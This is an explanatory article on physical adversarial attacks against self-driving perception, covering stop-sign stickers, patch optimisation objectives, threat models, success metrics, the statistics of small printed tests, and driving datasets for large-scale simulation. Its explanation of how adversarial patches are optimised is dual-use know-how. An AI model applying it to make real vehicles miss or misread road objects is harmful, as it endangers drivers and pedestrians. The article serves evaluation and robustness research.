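# Simulating Physical Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous-Driving Perception at Large Scale

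## What is a physical adversarial attack, and what does it mean to simulate one?

A physical adversarial attack is a change to the physical world, rather than to an image file, meant to make a machine-learning model err. On the road, the change may be a sticker on a stop sign, a poster laid over the sign or a specially painted car. The target is the vehicle's perception model, which uses data from cameras, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) or other sensors to detect objects, signs and lanes or estimate distances. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark of dangerous driving scenarios, divides physical attacks into adversarial patches, which are flat printed patterns on a surface, and adversarial camouflage, which is a texture that covers a three-dimensional object. In both cases, a program adjusts the colours step by step, guided by a perception model's output, to increase the model's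 error as much as it can.

Simulating such an attack means computing what the sensor would record if the altered object were in the scene, then running the perception model on that data. Nobody has to print the sticker or drive past it. The result is only as good as the computed data, and most of the difficulty lies in making that data accurate.

### One stop sign, from camera to brakes

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes the whole chain for the most studied case, a roadside stop sign.

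The camera delivers a stream of frames. The perception model here is a detector, which draws boxes on each frame and gives each box a class, such as "stop sign", and a confidence score. YOLO v2, an older detector that several of these studies use, divides each frame into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes per cell, for a total of 1,805. It drops every box whose score falls below a threshold and then removes overlapping duplicates.

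The tracker then links the boxes from successive frames into one continuing object. Wang and colleagues used a Kalman filter, which predicts where the sign should appear in the next frame and corrects the prediction when a new detection arrives, so a track can continue through a few frames in which the detector misses the sign. The planner uses the tracked objects to compute a path and a speed, and a controller converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands. At 30 miles per hour the braking distance is about 15 metres, so the car cannot stop in time if the sign enters the tracker when it is closer than that.

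A sticker affects the driving system only by altering the light that reaches the camera. The resulting error appears in the detector's output as a missing box, a wrong class or a score below the threshold. The tracker, planner and controller may all work as designed but receive wrong data.

Researchers can run a component-level test, which counts the errors of the perception model alone, or a system-level test, which measures what the whole vehicle does, such as how often it crosses the stop line. Wang and colleagues found that earlier work on making road objects vanish from a detector's output used only component-level tests.

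### From pixels to printed surfaces

Research on adversarial attacks began with digital attacks on image files. The attacker changes a photograph's pixels, within a small limit, to maximize the probability that the model assigns to a wrong class. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) points out that doing this on a vehicle would require control over the data passing from the camera to the model. An attacker who has only a sticker can't fully control how it appears in the camera image. The printer shifts its colours, distance shrinks it to a few pixels, the viewing angle skews it, sun and shade change its brightness, and the camera adds noise and blur. According to *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), this is why patterns made with the standard digital methods usually stop working outside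 the computer.

Their remedy was expectation over transformation (EOT). The optimiser no longer looks for a pattern that works in one image. It looks for one that works on average over many random changes of the kind that the world will impose. With the two extra terms that later work often adds, the objective for a patch is

$$\min_{p}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\; t\sim T}\Big[\,J\big(f(x\oplus t(p)),\,y\big)\Big]\;+\;\alpha\,\mathrm{NPS}(p)\;+\;\beta\,\mathrm{TV}(p)$$

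Here $p$ is the patch, given as the colours of all its pixels. $X$ is a collection of scenes, and $x$ is one scene drawn from it. $T$ is the chosen distribution of transformations, and $t$ is one random draw, such as a rotation by 12 degrees with slightly less light. The scene with the transformed patch in place is $x\oplus t(p)$, and $f$ is the perception model. The class at issue is $y$, and the loss $J$ is a number that gets smaller as the attack comes closer to its goal. For an attack that should make a stop sign vanish, Eykholt and colleagues set $J$ to the highest stop-sign probability in any box of the frame, because one box is enough for a detection. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all draws. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much printability (NPS) and smoothness (TV) count relative to the attack's effect.

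No computer can average over every possible view, so at each step the program samples a handful of transformations, calculates how the loss would change with each pixel of the patch, and shifts the pixels slightly in the favourable direction. This works only if every operation between patch and loss is differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in the input changes the output. For three-dimensional objects, Athalye and colleagues made rendering the object part of $t$. For a fixed pose, they treated each screen pixel as a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, and they recalculated the weights for each new pose.

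The attack's designer chooses which transformations to include in $T$. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a cardboard patch against person detectors using rotations of up to 20 degrees each way, random scaling, noise, and changes in brightness and contrast. Eykholt and colleagues added random positions after finding that their early patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the frame. However, Athalye and colleagues report that a wider range of transformations generally requires a more conspicuous pattern.

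$T$ is already a crude simulation, and a patch that works well in it can work less well in the physical world. Athalye and colleagues optimised textures for 200 pairs of a virtual object and a wrong class. Under random poses from the same distribution, the model returned the wrong class 83.4% of the time on average. They then had two objects 3D-printed in colour and photographed each one 100 times. The model classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball as an espresso in 59. The turtle's result was close to the simulated average and the baseball's was well below it, but two objects are too few to show which result is typical.

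The printability term, or non-printability score (NPS), goes back to Sharif and colleagues, who attacked face recognition with printed spectacle frames. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey of a decade of such work, explains the need for it: printers and screens reproduce only part of the colours that an image file can hold. In the version of Thys and colleagues,

$$\mathrm{NPS}(p)=\sum_{i,j}\;\min_{c\in C}\,\lvert p_{i,j}-c\rvert$$

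where $p_{i,j}$ is the colour of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and $C$ is a list of printable colours. Each pixel adds its distance to the nearest colour on the list, so a patch made entirely of listed colours scores zero. A zero does not guarantee a faithful print. Printers also shift colours that they can produce, and according to *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), a preprint on patches for cameras that look down from the air, the usual list is a fixed reference palette and not a measurement of the printer that the researchers used.

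The smoothness term is total variation (TV), which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{v_{i,j}^{2}+h_{i,j}^{2}}$$

where $v_{i,j}$ is the difference in colour between a pixel and its neighbour in the next row, and $h_{i,j}$ is the difference between the same pixel and its neighbour in the next column. Noisy patterns score high and patterns with soft transitions score low. Eykholt and colleagues adopted a variant of it after an earlier penalty had given them very pixelated stickers, which lost their effect as the camera moved away.

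*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) measured how much each ingredient contributes by varying them one at a time. The tests used patches against image classifiers, with the patches placed in computer reconstructions of real scenes. Without EOT, the patches had almost no effect once the viewpoint changed. Nearly all of the gain came from the geometric transformations, such as perspective, rotation and scale, while training on blur, noise and compression alone left the success rate close to zero in most views. Smoothness helped a little and printability hardly at all. The result for geometry is convincing. The result for printability is weaker evidence, because Yuan and Zhang rendered the patches in this comparison instead of printing them, and a renderer can show colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

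### What the attacker knows and aims at

An attack success rate means little without the threat model, the assumptions about what the attacker can do. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters, which the step-by-step optimisation above requires. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, describes two options for a black-box attacker, who lacks this knowledge. The attacker can optimise a pattern against one model and hope that it transfers to another, or can train a surrogate model to imitate the unknown one and attack that. Transfer is unreliable. For example, Thys and colleagues write that their patches did not transfer well to detectors of a completely different design. Houben and colleagues note that most published attacks assume white-box access, which a real attacker usually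 lacks, so most published success rates are closer to a bad case than to what an attacker without that access could expect.

Another assumption is how many objects one patch has to work on. An attacker can optimise a separate patch for each sign, with its particular background and light, or one patch for a whole class, such as all stop signs. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) chose one patch per class in *REAP*, a benchmark of patch attacks on road signs. They argue that this is more realistic and more alarming, since a single design could go onto any number of signs. Attacking with a shared patch is also harder. Against a detector that they had hardened by training it on patched images, 10-by-10-inch patches succeeded on 5.1% of signs when each class shared one patch and on 16.0% when each sign had its own.

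Attacks also differ in their goal. In a disappearance attack, the attacker wants the detector to return no box for a real object. In a misclassification attack, the attacker wants the detector to keep the box but give it the wrong class, such as labeling a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In a false-detection attack, which Eykholt and colleagues call a creation attack, the attacker wants the detector to report an object that isn't there, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

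The first two goals overlap. YOLO v2 gives each box one score for whether it contains any object and another for the class, and Thys and colleagues tried to lower each of them. Patches designed to lower the class score tended to make the detector report the person as something else, in one case a teddy bear. Lowering the object score alone hid people best. With that patch drawn into test photographs, the detector still found 26% of the people it had found without a patch, compared with 78% for a patch aimed at the class score alone and 87% for a patch of random noise. Covering part of a person with even random noise therefore prevents some detections, so a control like this is needed to tell how much of an effect comes from the optimised pattern.

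### Counting successes and misses

Three measures recur in this literature. The attack success rate (ASR), as Hingun and colleagues define it for signs, is

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{\text{number of signs detected without the patch but not with it}}{\text{number of signs detected without the patch}}$$

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of all real signs that the detector misses, including those it assigns to the wrong class. Researchers can calculate it with or without a patch.

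Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 signs without patches, and still finds 60 of those 90 with patches. The attack has succeeded on 30 of the 90 signs it could have affected, so the ASR is 33%. If the 10 signs the detector originally missed stay missed, it now misses 40 of the 100 signs, and the FNR rises from 10% to 40%. If the patches happen to make 4 of those 10 signs detectable, the FNR rises to 36% instead, while the ASR stays at 33%.

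Other studies calculate the success rate differently. Eykholt and colleagues divide the number of video frames without a detection by the total number of frames, whether or not the detector would have found the clean sign. Their method gives 40% here, because it includes the 10 signs that the detector missed even without a patch. Yuan and Zhang also count over all views, but for attacks meant to make an object disappear, they subtract the failure rate without the patch. They call the difference the attack gain, which is 30 percentage points in this example. So a rate of 33% in one study and 40% in another may describe the same outcome.

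ASR and FNR also depend on the detector's confidence threshold and on how much a predicted box must overlap the true one to count as correct. Eykholt and colleagues ran YOLO v2 with a confidence threshold of 0.1, while the version of Faster R-CNN (another widely used detector) on which they tested transfer had a default of 0.8. At these settings, a stop sign with a score of 0.5 counts as a detection for YOLO v2 but a miss for Faster R-CNN.

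Hingun and colleagues therefore also report mean average precision (mAP), which does not depend on a single confidence threshold. To compute it, one gradually lowers the threshold and records precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, against recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. The area under the resulting curve is the average precision for one class, and mAP is the mean over all classes, often also over several overlap requirements. It ranges from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100, and a successful attack lowers it. Because false alarms reduce precision, mAP also reflects false-detection attacks, which do not change ASR and FNR for the real signs. However, a reader cannot tell from a fall in mAP from 73 to 59 how many signs the detector missed.

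### Four ways to test

All of these measures need images of the manipulated object, which researchers obtain in four ways. They can print the pattern, attach it to a real object and film it, which captures every physical effect but only for the few objects and conditions they have time to test. They can digitally add the pattern to existing road photographs, as Hingun and colleagues did for more than 14,000 signs. They can build an entire synthetic street in a game-engine simulator such as CARLA, where they control the weather, traffic and camera position. Or they can photograph a real place from many sides, reconstruct it as a three-dimensional model and render the patched object from viewpoints that were not photographed, as Yuan and Zhang do.

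## Why have these attacks so often been tested with a few printed objects?

In 2017, researchers did not know whether a printed pattern could mislead the detector in a moving car. One working sign was enough to show that it could, so they printed one or two, filmed them and reported how many frames the detector got wrong. Later teams copied the procedure, partly to compare their results with the earlier ones.

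### The dispute over stop signs

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) credits Kurakin and colleagues with the first physical attack, in 2016. They printed altered images, photographed the prints with a phone and found that a classifier still misread many of them. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected that such experiments had ignored the many distances and angles from which a car sees a sign.

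Lu and colleagues altered 100 of their own stop-sign photographs with three standard digital methods, none of which accounted for changes in viewpoint. In the cropped image files, YOLO recognised at most 3% of the altered signs. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, to imitate a full-size sign a few metres away. With the method that worked best at 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 29% of the altered prints and 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres it detected 27% and 28%, so the attack had almost no effect. Only about 28 signs could be used to measure the effect at that distance, because YOLO missed the rest even when they were unaltered. One set of coarser patterns, designed to fool a sign classifier, worked better from farther away. It cut YOLO's detections by 30% at 0.5 metres and by 77% at 1.5 metres, though on only 30 signs.

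For a road test, Lu and colleagues attached printed signs to a real stop sign, one at a time, and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In one case it reported a sports ball for two frames. They argued that a car could discard such errors by taking a majority vote over successive frames. They wrote that adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact" unless someone could make patterns that worked from most viewpoints.

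The same month, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) presented patterns optimised over photographs of a sign from many positions. They knew of no standard way to test a physical attack, so they proposed a two-stage test. In the lab, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres), and angle, from 0 to 60 degrees. On the road, they filmed from a car approaching from about 250 feet (76 metres) at up to 20 miles per hour and evaluated every tenth frame. One classifier classified a stop sign with black and white stickers as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 photographs and in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Similar stickers made for another classifier succeeded in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the frames.

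However, a classifier only labels a picture that already shows little besides the sign, and the team had cropped every picture by hand. In October, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same photographs and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as the real ones. The paper's explanation was that tight cropping and resizing remove most of the effect of distance and angle, whereas a detector has to find the sign itself. Its boxes seldom fit exactly, so the pattern shifts around inside them. Eykholt and colleagues later found partial support for this. When they cropped the pictures semi-randomly, the stickers' success rate fell from 100% to an average of 70% on one classifier and from 80% to 60% on the other.

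By December both sides had fooled a detector. In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) showed several phone pictures and a short video in which YOLO detected a stickered stop sign only once the camera was close. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) reported physical objects that also fooled detectors, although their method needed large changes to the image.

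Eykholt and colleagues reported their first frame counts in 2018. They filmed a full-size poster and a pair of stickers for several seconds at a time, starting 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign. They had optimised the patterns against YOLO v2 only. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the stop sign.

| Detector | Poster, indoors | Stickers, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, outdoors |
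|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

These numbers answer the question Lu and colleagues asked in July 2017, at least for distances up to 9 metres. They are poor estimates of how often the attack would work elsewhere, because the two hundred frames come from a few seconds of video in which each frame closely resembles the one before.

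### What later teams printed

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked Faster R-CNN with whole printed stop signs. They altered only the red area so that people could still read the white lettering. They photographed each sign indoors from the same 15 positions the Eykholt team used. The detector labelled the most successful sign as a person in 13 of the 15 photographs. It labelled another sign, designed to be detected as a sports ball, as a sports ball in only 6, but it did not report a stop sign as its top answer in 14.

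They then filmed three of the signs from a car in a parking lot, starting about 200 feet (61 metres) away and driving at 5 to 15 miles per hour. A real stop sign stood beside each altered one as a control. The detector found the real sign in every frame, but it recognised an altered sign as a stop sign in only one of the 1,217 frames across the three videos.

An unaltered print would have been a better control for the parking-lot test than a real sign. Lu and colleagues had noticed on their own drives that the detector picked up even unaltered prints later than a real sign, which was larger and more reflective. Some of the misses in the parking lot may therefore have come from the printing rather than the pattern. The patterns' effect also depended heavily on the model. Chen and colleagues ran their indoor photographs through eight detectors, and six of them found a stop sign in all 15 pictures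 of the sign whose pattern had no particular target class.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, tried to extend the range. They printed stickers on an office printer, put them on a stop sign they had bought, and filmed it with two phones from 5 to 25 metres, at four angles up to 60 degrees, on a sunny day and a cloudy one. YOLO v3 missed the sign in 70% of frames between 10 and 15 metres and in 89% between 20 and 25 metres. Over the whole range, it missed the sign in 60% of frames from straight ahead and 83% from 60 degrees. Zhao and colleagues also filmed the clean sign and found that a wide angle alone did not explain the misses. But like the Eykholt team in 2018, they counted every miss as a success, so some of the success at long range may come from small signs that the detector would have missed without the stickers.

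They also printed a 60-centimetre poster to make the detector report a stop sign that wasn't there. This attack, by contrast, became less reliable with distance. On the cloudy day it succeeded in over 98% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. On the sunny day its success rate dropped quickly beyond 15 metres, which Zhao and colleagues attributed to reflections.

Researchers extended the idea from signs to the road surface. In *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed patterns that look like dirty patches on the road to attack a lane-keeping system, which steers the car to stay between the lane markings. Each steering error changes what the camera records next, so they had to account for the links between successive frames when optimising the pattern. In their preliminary results, the system drove out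 of its lane in as little as 1.3 seconds. This indicates how little time a driver might have to react, but it doesn't measure how often the attack works. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) deals with the same kind of attack on automated lane centering.

### Why researchers kept printing

The main reason is that results on image files can differ greatly from results on photographs of printed objects. In the first experiment by Lu and colleagues, the detector recognised between 0% and 3% of the altered signs as files, but between 29% and 57% after the team printed them and photographed them from half a metre. Tests on the files alone would have made the attack look nearly perfect. Eykholt and colleagues argued in 2017 that computed changes of angle and brightness can miss physical effects, so they included real photographs of signs when optimising their patterns.

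Researchers had little reason to trust the digital tests of the time over tests with printed objects, because the digital patches were placed in ways that no one could reproduce with a real patch on a real sign. According to Hingun and colleagues, researchers usually pasted a square patch parallel to the image's edges, often at an arbitrary position, and ignored the lighting and the angle of the object underneath.

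Researchers who cannot load images into a commercial car's closed software have to put the altered object in front of its camera. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* describes two such tests on Tesla cars, one with false lane markings on the road and one with a translucent patch.

Researchers often chose the stop sign because it was convenient and because earlier studies had used it. Chen and colleagues picked it for its importance to self-driving cars, but also because it is flat and easy to print on paper, whereas a printed dog is unlikely to be mistaken for a real one. Zhao and colleagues also attacked cars, monitors and traffic lights, but they reported their detailed measurements for the stop sign because the two earlier detector studies had used it. A large part of the physical evidence from these years therefore concerns stop signs, which may be easier or harder to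 attack than other objects.

Not everyone accepted that a working printed sign demonstrated a serious danger. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that an attacker could put a bag over a stop sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over, all with less effort and expertise. Signs also blow over in the wind, and detectors misread some unaltered ones, so the designers of a self-driving car already have to plan for missed stop signs. This is a good reason to doubt that someone who only wants a car to miss a sign would use a printed pattern, but it is a weaker argument against testing. Designers still need to know how many more signs the car will miss when someone attaches a pattern, and they can't measure that from a single successful sign.

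### What a printed test costs

Printing is slow. Chen and colleagues report that one sign could take more than 30 minutes to produce, not counting the time to transport and film it. To save time, they used a photo printer for their strong patterns and a large-format printer for the fainter ones. The strong version of the "person" sign succeeded in 13 of 15 photographs and the faint version in 2. The strength of the pattern probably explains most of that difference, but the experiment cannot rule out an effect from the different printers. With only 15 photographs per sign, a single photograph changes the success rate by almost 7 percentage points.

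Researchers cannot put misleading stop signs on public roads where other people are driving, so Chen and colleagues used a parking lot and drove slowly. Wang and colleagues give 25 to 35 miles per hour as the common speed range on roads with stop signs. Neither team's cars went that fast in their road tests.

Researchers also cannot control the weather. Eykholt and colleagues did not control the ambient light in their 2017 tests, and the light in Chen and colleagues' recordings varied with the conditions on the day. Zhao and colleagues did better by filming at the same hours on a sunny day and a cloudy day, but they had only one day of each. The success rate of the 2018 stickers fell from 85.0% indoors to 63.5% outdoors. The light, the background and the camera's movement may all have contributed, and nobody could repeat the outdoor run with only one of them changed.

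The most serious drawback for measuring risk is that results from different teams cannot be directly compared, so a reader cannot tell from these papers which attack is stronger. The teams used different detectors, cameras, printers and confidence thresholds, and they defined success differently. Zhao and colleagues' comparison lists their own attack as working up to 25 metres and 60 degrees, and Chen and colleagues' attack up to 12 metres and 15 degrees. Yet Chen and colleagues' "person" sign had also worked at 45 degrees from 5 feet, and the drives in the parking lot had started 61 metres away.

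Repeating an earlier test is difficult. When Wang and colleagues asked for the source code of three published stop-sign attacks, none of the teams could provide it. They did obtain and print the sign images that Zhao and colleagues had used against Faster R-CNN. Zhao and colleagues had reported outdoor success rates above 78% against that detector. Wang and colleagues measured a rate of 5.2% with the sign at the roadside and a different pretrained copy of Faster R-CNN. They suspect that the different copy caused the drop.

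One answer to these problems is to photograph many printed patches once and let everyone run their detectors on the same pictures. Braunegg and colleagues did this with APRICOT, a collection of about 1,000 photographs of real scenes that contain a printed patch. The light, the printing and the camera are all real, and two teams can compare their detectors directly. But as Hingun and colleagues note, nobody can change the design, size or position of the patches after they are photographed. A researcher can use the collection to test a new detector against old patches, but not to optimise a new patch against that detector, as a white-box attacker would. To test a new patch, the researcher has to print it and take new photographs.

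### How much of the research this describes

Research on these attacks includes both physical and digital tests, and it would be wrong to conclude that most of it relies on printed objects. In introducing their benchmark, Hingun and colleagues cite eight papers for small physical tests and another eight for digital ones. They chose these papers to support an argument and did not count the literature, so the even split is weak evidence of the true proportions. The two groups also overlap. Elsewhere in the same paper, they cite Brown and colleagues' paper introducing the adversarial patch as an example of both, and many of the numbers in a paper with a printed demonstration may come from image files. Other studies use no printed objects and run entirely in simulators such as CARLA.

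The evidence shows only that researchers who test these attacks physically usually do so with very few objects. Printing is cheap enough for a small team, at least for stop signs. Adversarial camouflage for a whole car is harder to test, because each new texture would require wrapping or repainting the car, while in a simulator it requires only a new image file.

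## What can a large dataset show that a few printed signs cannot?

Researchers need hundreds or thousands of signs to measure how often an attack works, how much that depends on the sign and the light, and whether another attack works better. Nobody prints that many, but road datasets already contain them.

### Eight out of ten

Suppose an attack succeeds on 8 of 10 signs. The observed success rate is 80%, but ten other signs might have given 60% or 100%. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, which comes from a rule whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. The simplest rule, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives an impossible 55% to 105% here. The Wilson interval stays between 0 and 100%:

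$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of trials, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Eight successes in 10 trials give an interval of about 49% to 94%, and 8,000 in 10,000 give about 79% to 81%.

The margin of error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many signs. Measuring a rate near 80% to within 5 percentage points either way takes about 250 signs, and getting within 1 point takes about 6,000. Chen and colleagues reported that each print took 30 minutes or more, so printing 250 signs separately would take over 120 hours, not including filming.

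Eight successes in 10 independent trials are good evidence that the true success rate is well above 20%. Hingun and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that one typically cannot draw statistical conclusions from the small samples in printed tests. The bigger problem is that the trials in a printed test are rarely independent.

### Frames, signs and scenes

A video camera records about 30 frames per second, so a short drive past one sign yields hundreds of frames. Because successive frames are similar, a detector that misses the sign in one will probably miss it in the next.

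Let $r$ be the correlation between two frames of the same clip: 0 if they are no more alike than frames from different clips, and 1 if every frame of a clip gives the same result. If a single frame's result has variance $\sigma^2$, the average over $m$ frames of one clip has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl(1+(m-1)\,r\bigr)$$

For independent frames it would be $\sigma^2/m$. So $n$ frames in clips of $m$ frames each carry only as much information as

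$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent observations. The table works this out for 400 frames and a correlation of 0.5, a value chosen for illustration.

| How the 400 frames arise | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 1 clip of 400 frames | 2 |
| 10 clips of 40 frames | 20 |
| 100 clips of 4 frames | 160 |
| 400 clips of 1 frame | 400 |

Longer clips and faster cameras hardly help, because one clip can never count for more than $1/r$ observations, however many frames it has.

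The stickers that Eykholt and colleagues filmed outdoors in 2018 made YOLO v2 miss the stop sign in 146 of the clip's 230 frames. Treating the frames as independent gives an interval of 57% to 69% for the miss rate. If the correlation between frames is 0.5, the 230 frames count as about two observations, and the interval widens to about 15% to 95%. The true correlation is unknown, and it can't be estimated from one clip because that requires comparing the variation within clips to the variation between them.

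Large datasets also show the same signs repeatedly. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, presented the Waymo Open Dataset, recorded in and around San Francisco, Mountain View and Phoenix. It contains 3.2 million boxes around signs but only about 23,000 distinct signs, so each sign appears about 139 times on average. If the correlation between boxes of the same sign is 0.5, the 3.2 million boxes provide about as much information as 46,000 independent observations.

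Even distinct signs aren't fully independent if they stand on the same street, because they share the weather, the camera and often the background. A study should therefore report how many signs and scenes it tested, and calculate its confidence interval from scenes rather than individual signs. One common method, the cluster bootstrap, draws whole scenes at random, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original dataset, and then recalculates the success rate. It repeats this a thousand times or more and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

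The patch itself is another shared factor. A study that puts one patch on 10,000 signs measures that patch's effect precisely but provides less evidence about the method that produced it, because the method might have yielded a better or worse patch from another random start.

### Comparing attacks, and comparing signs

Teams that share a dataset can test their attacks on identical images, which makes comparisons fairer and much more sensitive. Suppose attack A succeeds on 300 of 1,000 signs and attack B on 270. If the attacks were tested on different sets of signs, the 95% confidence interval for the 3-point difference would run from about −1 to +7 points, so B could still be better. Now suppose they were tested on the same signs, and both succeeded on 250, A alone on another 50, and B alone on another 20. The interval would run from about 1.4 to 4.6 points. It is narrower because the signs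 on which both attacks succeed or both fail no longer add noise to the comparison.

The ranking of attacks can still depend on the detector. Hingun and colleagues ran two published attack algorithms, each with two optimisation methods, on the same signs. The variant with the highest average success rate against Faster R-CNN (41.2%) ranked third of the four against another detector, YOLOF.

Other teams can also download the images and code and repeat the test. A complete run on the 14,000 signs took Hingun and colleagues five hours or less. Repeating the test checks the calculation, but it does not measure how much real prints vary, because the images stay the same.

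With thousands of signs, researchers can also split the results into groups and see that a patch can affect other signs very differently from the stop sign. In one comparison by Hingun and colleagues, a 10-inch patch made Faster R-CNN fail on 27.7% of octagonal signs, 3.8% of upside-down triangles and 89.1% of small diamonds. The average of 39.2% gives each of the 11 sign shapes equal weight. Weighting the shapes by how often they occur in the benchmark would lower it to roughly 32%, since over half of the signs are circles.

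Splitting the data into groups makes the confidence intervals wide again. The success rates for circles (26.2%) and pentagons (26.0%) are nearly equal, but the benchmark has 7,971 circles and only 133 pentagons. If the team had tested every sign, the interval would be about 25% to 27% for circles and 19% to 34% for pentagons. The actual intervals are wider because the team had to set some signs aside to make the patches. Also, if a study reports 95% intervals for a hundred groups, on average about five of those intervals will miss the true value.

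Conditions such as darkness have the same problem. In the validation part of the Waymo dataset, 23 of the 202 scenes are at night. If a study tested one sign in each night scene and the attack failed every time, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

Darkness also changes the detector's ordinary performance, which complicates the comparison between day and night. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) compared three detectors without any attack on *nuScenes*, another large driving dataset. On night scenes, mAP was lower than on the whole validation set, by 36% for the lidar-based detector and by 55% and 58% for the two camera-based ones. The usual ASR leaves out objects that the detector misses without a patch, so at night it covers only the objects that are easier to detect. A study that compares day with night should therefore also report the FNR with and without the patch.

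### Which dataset allows which test

The best dataset depends on the manipulation. To put a patch on a sign in a photograph, a program needs a mask that marks exactly which pixels belong to the sign. To group results by sign type, researchers need a type label for every sign. Testing the tracker as well as the detector requires video, and attacks on both camera and lidar require matching recordings from the two sensors.

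To draw a patch at its true size, a program also needs the distance to the sign and the camera's calibration, which describes how the lens projects the world onto the image. A flat object of width $W$, facing the camera at distance $Z$, is about $w = fW/Z$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. The front camera in the Waymo dataset produces images 1,920 pixels wide with a field of view of about 50 degrees, so $f$ is about 2,040. A 10-inch (25 cm) patch is then about 26 pixels wide at 20 metres and 10 pixels wide at 50 metres. When the camera and distance were unknown, Hingun and colleagues had to assume a standard physical size for each kind of sign.

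The table compares six datasets that a study could use.

| Dataset | Recordings | Sensors | Traffic-sign labels | Masks | Manipulations it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapillary Vistas | 25,000 single photographs, worldwide | Many different cameras; distances unknown | 174,541 public labels; front or back only | Yes | Patches on signs in single images |
| Mapillary Traffic Sign | 100,000 photographs, worldwide | Many different cameras; distances unknown | 313 types | No | Tests by sign type, with estimated sign outlines |
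| Waymo Open | 1,150 sequences of 20 seconds, US | 5 cameras, 5 lidars; calibrated | About 23,000 signs, in lidar data only; no type | None in the original release | Objects at known distances, over many frames and in lidar |
| nuScenes | 1,000 sequences of 20 seconds, Boston and Singapore | 6 cameras, 1 lidar, 5 radars; calibrated | None | None in the main set | Altered vehicles and obstacles, across several sensors |
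| BDD100K | 100,000 videos of 40 seconds, US | Drivers' own cameras, with position and motion data | Boxes; no type | 10,000 images | Patches in varied weather and light; video tests |
| KITTI | 22 sequences, 1.5 hours in total, Karlsruhe | Stereo cameras, 1 lidar; calibrated | None | About 8,000 frames, in an extension | Small tests on vehicles at known distances |

Of the two datasets from Mapillary, a platform for user-uploaded street photographs, only Vistas has masks and only the Traffic Sign Dataset has sign types. Ertler, Mislej and colleagues (2019), in *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*, selected photographs from every inhabited continent, with 20% each from North America, Europe and Asia. They also required the selected images to be far apart so that the same sign would not keep reappearing. By comparison, a Russian dataset they list has 104,358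 boxes but only 15,630 different signs.

Even a worldwide collection has few examples of many sign types. Of the 257,543 signs in the fully labelled images, 82,724 belong to one of the 313 types, and another 85,122 were too small, blurred or hidden for the annotators to classify. These unreadable signs also matter for a study of attacks, because cars pass them on the road.

*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) contains dashboard videos from tens of thousands of drivers, with about as many recorded at night as by day. Annotators labelled only one frame of most videos, so each labelled image usually shows a different place. This makes the images good for counting independent scenes but less useful for following one sign. For tracking, 2,000 of the videos have labels at five frames per second.

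BDD100K also shows why a detector should be trained on images similar to those it is tested on. Yu and colleagues found that a model trained on German city streets failed to recognise unaltered American traffic signs. Testing an attack on American images with that model would mix the attack's effect with the model's ordinary errors.

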